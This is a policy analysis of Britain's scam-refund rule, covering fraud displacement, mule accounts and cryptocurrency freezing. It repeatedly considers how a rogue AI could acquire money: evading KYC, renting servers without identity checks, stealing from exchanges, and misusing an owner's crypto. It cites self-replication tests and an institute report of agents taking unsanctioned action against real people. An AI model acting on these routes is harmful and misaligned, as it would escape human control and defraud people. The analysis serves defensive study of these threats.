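A surge in attacks could also lead firms to restrict service instead of improving their checks. The £85,000 cap applies to each claim, and nothing caps a firm's total. For most firms in the evaluation, annual refund costs either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one firm they rose by 2.6% of revenue. If successful fraud against that firm tripled, its refunds would cost at least 7.8% of revenue. The evaluation assumes that a typical bank spends 60% of its income on costs, and for such a bank, refunds on that scale would take about a fifth of profit. A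 firm might then find it cheaper to turn away risky customers than to check them.

There are early signs of such restrictions, but not of a general retreat. Some firms told Frontier Economics that they had limited or blocked payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, frozen more accounts and tightened their checks on new customers. Tred, a small British financial technology company, left the market in early 2025 and gave the rule as a key reason. The Payment Systems Regulator says there is no evidence of market exits. The evaluators mention Tred but report no clear increase in closures or insolvencies.

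Restrictions would probably make it harder for a rogue AI to open accounts or move money. But they would also shut out honest customers who look unusual to a bank, such as new migrants or people who send money abroad. The restrictions may not last, because politicians and regulators would come under pressure to relax them.

### Measuring the effect of liability

The simplest way to improve the evaluation would be to wait until the end of March 2027, when victims of every scam in its first year will have had at least 18 months to report it. Repeating the comparison with an 18-month window would show whether the 21% fall remains once more of the slow investment and romance scams are included. The results could be ready close to the regulator's decision in May.

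Comparing businesses just below and just above the rule's limit of ten staff could help estimate the effect of liability on fraud losses. A business with nine employees is similar to one with 11 and may use the same bank, but the bank must refund only the smaller one. If losses fell after October 2024 among businesses just below the limit but not among those just above it, liability would be the likely cause. The comparison could understate the effect, because better monitoring of incoming payments protects both groups. It could also overstate the effect if fraudsters switched to the larger businesses.

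Neither test would isolate AI fraud, and a box on the claim form would be unreliable because victims often can't tell whether they dealt with an AI. Investigators could take a random sample of claims and check any recordings and message logs for signs of automated conversation. If the sample also included attempts that banks stopped, even a few hundred cases would show whether AI-run scams get past banks' controls more often than other scams.

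Banks could also measure how quickly they respond to each new type of scam, whatever its cause, by recording the weeks from the first claims until losses start to fall. If that time is getting shorter, liability is making banks adapt. If losses stay high while firms keep paying, they are treating refunds as a running cost. Payment records since September 2025 should show whether firms stopped the mid-2025 wave of low-value scams or simply refunded the victims.

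## Receiving accounts, cryptocurrency and fraud that moves elsewhere

A refund rule gives banks a reason to stop the payments it covers. When banks keep blocking these payments, criminals may give up, or they may tell victims to send the money by a route that banks watch less closely. The 21% fall in fraud over Faster Payments is a sign of hardening only if a large share of the criminals gave up.

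### Fraud outside the refund rule

Frontier Economics compared several kinds of fraud that the October 2024 rule leaves out.

| Type of fraud | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments from personal accounts to foreign banks | £21m | £60m |
| Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | about £59m | about £153m |
| Scam transfers between accounts at the same firm | under 2,000 cases | nearly 18,000 cases |
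| Unauthorised card fraud | £551m | £595m |
| Unauthorised remote banking fraud | £152m | £104m |

International losses therefore rose by £39 million a year while losses over Faster Payments fell by £73 million. The rule gives victims of the three kinds of scam payment no right to a refund. Which? (2026), a British consumer organisation, took the growth in same-bank and international transfers as evidence of more sophisticated AI scams, but the figures do not record whether a scam used AI.

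Criminals have more reason to respond to bank monitoring than to whether victims get refunds, and banks monitor most closely the kinds of fraud they have to refund. Some smaller firms told Frontier Economics that they had moved resources to those kinds of fraud and away from others. Other firms said that the new monitoring helped them against every kind. Tighter control of British mule accounts could also push gangs to use foreign ones.

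Frontier Economics estimates that the rule has a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year, but this would fall to zero if between 44% and 74% of the £39 million rise in international losses was displaced fraud. It also gives a higher estimate of the fall in covered fraud, £91 million a year, which assumes that scams that victims are slow to report fell as much as the rest. On that estimate, the rule would roughly break even if the whole rise in international losses was displaced fraud.

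The rise in cryptocurrency scams can't simply be added to the bill, because many firms already include those scams in their Faster Payments totals.

### Displacement or growth

To say how much fraud moved, researchers would need to know how much there would have been without the rule. A before-and-after study can't measure that directly.

International losses were steady from 2020 to 2023 and then more than doubled, but a large part of the rise came before the rule took effect. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports that these losses, including those of business customers, rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £49.9 million in 2024, and the rule was in force for less than three months of 2024. Some of the rise could still be displacement, since some firms may have tightened their controls once the regulator settled the rule in December 2023.

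Cryptocurrency losses were already growing before that date. They grew faster while firms were preparing for the rule, then fell slightly once it was in force, although the number of claims kept rising. The overall increase from £59 million to £153 million was equivalent to growth of 61% a year. If losses would have grown that fast without the rule, it displaced nothing into cryptocurrency. Growth of 30% a year would have brought them to about £100 million, leaving £53 million of the actual total unexplained. These estimates are rough because Frontier Economics scaled them up from 13 firms with a little over half of the market.

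The bias can also run in the opposite direction. A bank that gets better at spotting deceived customers may stop some of their payments abroad, so international losses might have been even higher without the rule.

Most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed believed that fraud moves elsewhere when controls tighten. One compared it to a balloon that bulges in another place when squeezed, and another said that fraudsters respond to a new control "within a couple of days". The evaluators also cite Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller, who studied 1.19 million posts on cybercrime forums and found more discussion of getting round anti-fraud technology after firms deployed it. Forum posts are weaker evidence than losses, but they do show criminals looking for a way round. The evaluators concluded that the rule had probably displaced some fraud, but they couldn't say how much.

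Britain's total losses are less ambiguous. They were about £1.17 billion in both 2023 and 2024, and £1.28 billion in 2025. UK Finance's figures for the first half of 2026, in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), show a further rise of 8%. Unauthorised losses fell by 2%, but APP losses rose by 22% to £316 million. If fraud had only changed channels, the total would have stayed level. Some of the £126.3 million lost to investment scams probably went to scams that began years earlier. Even so, the figures do not yet show a fall in total losses, which the stricter definition of hardening requires.

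A rogue AI could probably move its fraud to another country faster than a gang could. A gang that has always used British mules needs new contacts to collect money abroad. An AI that already talks to victims in many countries might only have to change the payment instructions, provided it already had an account to receive the money.

### The accounts that receive the money

A bank can catch a mule account when somebody applies for it, when suspicious money arrives, or when that money is about to leave.

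Firms carry out KYC checks when a customer applies. They check an identity document, often against a live picture of the applicant's face, and decide whether to accept the customer. Several firms told Frontier Economics that they had added machine-learning models at this stage, looked for patterns associated with known scammers, or started to refuse more applicants.

An attacker can avoid applying for an account by taking over one whose owner passed the check years ago. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reports that organisations filed over 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database between January and June 2026, a record for the first half of a year. Account takeover and identity fraud, in which a criminal uses somebody else's personal details, drove the increase. Some of the rise may come from firms detecting more fraud.

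Mule networks make incoming payments difficult to monitor. Suppose the furniture importer's £28,000 reaches a mule account, and the holder sends it on in four equal parts to accounts at other banks. Bankers call those four accounts second-generation mules because they receive money from another mule and never directly from a victim. The first bank can see the full £28,000 arrive and leave, but each of the others sees only £7,000 arrive from another bank's customer, with no victim to report it. Several firms said they now trace the links between accounts and freeze whole accounts, including some whose holders may not know they are part of a mule network.

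Firms can trace the links among their own accounts much more easily than across the industry. One small firm said that suspects it blocked then opened accounts elsewhere, and called the problem "endless". Data sharing is worthwhile only once most firms take part, and smaller firms doubt that they would gain enough to cover the cost. Efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled.

The checks also varied widely between firms before the rule. Relative to the payments they handled, the firms with the highest rates received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as those with the lowest. The firms with the highest rates have since reduced them the most, but an attacker can still look for the weakest firm, and an AI could try them all.

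### Why banks recover so little

The receiving firm can return only the money still in the account, and claims made since the rule began show how much that is.

| Firm that sent the money | Share of claimed value returned | Share of claims with some money returned |
|---|---|---|
| Large, followed the voluntary code | 19% | about 33% |
| Medium or large, outside the code | 11% | 17% |
| Small, followed the code | 5–6% | 16% |
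| Small, outside the code | 5–6% | 23% |
| All firms | 16% | 28% |

Receiving firms returned some money in 28% of claims and nothing in the other 72%. If the 28% were of typical size, the firms returned a little over half of the money in each.

Speed explains much of this. A mule can send the money on as quickly as it arrived, while the victim of an investment scam may take months to report it. Larger firms may do better because they have staff and procedures for trying to recover money.

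Receiving firms now owe half of each refund, so they have a reason to freeze whatever stolen money is left. It is not known whether they recover more as a result, because Frontier Economics had no recovery figures from before the rule.

### What accounts cost an attacker

AI makes it cheaper to talk to victims, but an attacker still needs accounts to receive the money, so checks on those accounts may hinder an AI more than callbacks that staff sometimes skip. Suppose a mule charges £500 for the use of an account and the bank freezes it after three thefts (both numbers are invented). Each theft then costs the attacker about £167 in account fees. That hardly matters to somebody stealing £28,000 at a time, but it is more than a £90 scam brings in.

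So monitoring could make small frauds unprofitable even for an attacker whose labour is almost free. If banks froze accounts after a single theft, the attacker would need to steal more than £500 each time to cover the cost. Bank reviewers have least time for these small frauds, and the £100 excess allows firms to leave them unrefunded.

An AI might save the £500 by opening accounts itself or taking over other people's. It could also recruit mules by message, as gangs do, though any recruit could go to the police or keep the money.

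### Tests of identity checks and computing purchases

The best public evidence on whether an AI could get accounts without human help comes from RepliBench, UK AISI's set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. The tests include passing the KYC checks required for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

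These are averages over the 11 tasks, so they don't give the success rate for identity checks alone. UK AISI described the skills as improving "only in controlled, simplified environments". It warned that success on the tasks does not guarantee success outside the test, and thought that models of the time were unlikely to replicate in real conditions.

A model trying to replicate would also have to complete several steps in a row without anybody noticing. With a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each failure would give somebody a chance to notice.

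The five best models in 2025 did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and stay there. This suggests that bank checks defend the part of the process that models find easiest. The checks matter more there because the models' own weaknesses give less protection, but they also have to work against the models' strongest skills.

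These results are out of date, because developers have released several generations of stronger models since summer 2025. As of late November 2026, no title on the UK AISI blog announced a newer round of the identity-check or computing-purchase tests. Current models would probably do better, but nobody has published by how much. The institute disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its hacking tests. That is evidence about whether agents stay within their instructions, but it is little evidence of whether they could open a bank account.

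Even a current score would leave out how a real bank monitors customers' behaviour after approving their accounts, because a simplified test ends when the model passes the check.

### Tracing and freezing cryptocurrency

In a typical cryptocurrency scam, the victim opens an account at an exchange, a company that trades coins for ordinary money, and pays into it from their bank. They then buy coins and send them to the fraudster. The bank sees a customer paying an exchange, often into the customer's own account, so a check on the payee's name finds nothing wrong.

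Money in cryptocurrency is in some ways easier to follow than a bank transfer. Bitcoin and most other large cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every transaction, with the amount, the time and the addresses involved. But an address is a string of characters with no name attached. Investigators group addresses that seem to have the same owner and follow the coins, but they can put a name to the money only if it reaches an exchange that has identified its customers.

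Thieves can make cryptocurrency harder to trace. They can use services that mix many people's coins together or currencies that hide the details of each transaction. They can also move the money from one currency to another, which forces investigators to match transactions across two records.

Whether anyone can freeze the money depends on what form it takes and who holds it:

- An exchange can freeze coins in a customer's account, because it holds them on the customer's behalf. It loses that power when the coins leave.
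- The issuer of a stablecoin, a token that the issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum such as one dollar, can often block an address so that its tokens cannot move. Tether and Circle, the companies behind the two best-known dollar stablecoins, both have this power and usually use it at the request of police or a court.
- Nobody issues bitcoin, so no company can block it. If the owner keeps the secret key that controls the coins, police have to get hold of the key or wait for the coins to reach an exchange.

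As with mule accounts, freezing therefore depends on speed. Somebody has to discover the theft, trace the tokens and persuade the issuer to act before the thief swaps them for a coin that nobody can block. The response in the Fideuram case started slowly, and investigators believe that the roughly €39.5 million still missing had been converted into cryptocurrency.

### An AI that never deals with a bank

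All of this assumes that the attacker takes money from a bank customer. A rogue AI might get cryptocurrency in other ways, and would then face fewer of these checks.

| How the AI gets money | Checks before the money moves | Who could freeze it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deceives a customer into a bank transfer | Callback, name check, payment delay | The receiving bank |
| Deceives a customer into buying and sending coins | The bank's controls on payments to exchanges, and the exchange's own checks | The exchange until the coins leave, then possibly a stablecoin issuer |
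| Steals coins from an exchange | The exchange's own security | Other exchanges and stablecoin issuers |
| Does paid work for coins | Whatever the client does to vet a contractor | The same companies, if anybody suspects something |

Theft from an exchange can bring in far more than impersonation. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). But a theft of that size sends tracing firms and police forces looking for the money. An AI that needed only enough to rent some servers would do better to steal less and attract less attention.

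Paid work is the hardest route for the financial system to detect. The client gets what they paid for, so nobody reports a crime or asks for a freeze, and there is no fraud for callbacks, holds, name checks or reimbursement to address. The AI would still have to find clients and compete with other sellers, and it might earn very little.

An AI agent might also misuse cryptocurrency that its owner has let it access. UK AISI found that companies were already using AI systems to transfer cryptocurrency and other assets.

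An AI that wanted to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money would normally have to use an exchange and pass a KYC check. It might avoid the check by paying coins directly to a seller of computing power who asked no questions. The forum participant who rented three GPU servers in 2024 without an identity check found such a gap. The important defenders on these routes are therefore exchanges, stablecoin issuers and companies that rent out computing power. We cannot judge from the British evidence on banks how well they would do.

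This weakens the hardening view, but bank checks still have some use. Breaking into an exchange takes exceptional hacking skill, and a system with that skill would be dangerous for reasons unrelated to money. A less capable rogue AI might have to rely on simple fraud, where accounts and monitoring still matter. Bank checks may therefore be most useful against AI systems that can hold a conversation but can't break into an exchange, and that group could shrink as models improve.

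### Counting losses in every channel

The regulator plans to decide on changes to the refund rule in May 2027, which gives it time to set up a better study than was possible in 2024. Payment firms could report every scam by payment date and route, including foreign accounts, cryptocurrency exchanges, same-firm transfers and cards, and count each loss once. If covered losses fell after the change and total losses fell by about as much, little fraud would have moved to other routes. Exchanges would need to report what happened to coins after they left the exchange, since a bank's records stop there.

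Introducing a change at some firms before others would provide the missing comparison, but fraud moving between firms could distort it. Suppose two groups of banks each have £100 million of fraud, and a new rule for one group pushes £20 million of it into the other. A researcher who compared the resulting £80 million and £120 million would credit the rule with preventing £40 million of fraud, although the total hadn't changed. The study would have to report the combined total as well as the difference.

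A bank could let testers submit account applications from an AI and from skilled people, using test identities it had approved. The testers would record how many accounts the bank opened, how long each one lasted and how much test money passed through before a freeze. If the AI opened many accounts but lost nearly all of them within a day, monitoring would be catching accounts that KYC checks had missed. Exchanges and computing providers could run the same test, and their results might matter more than the bank's in the case of a rogue AI.
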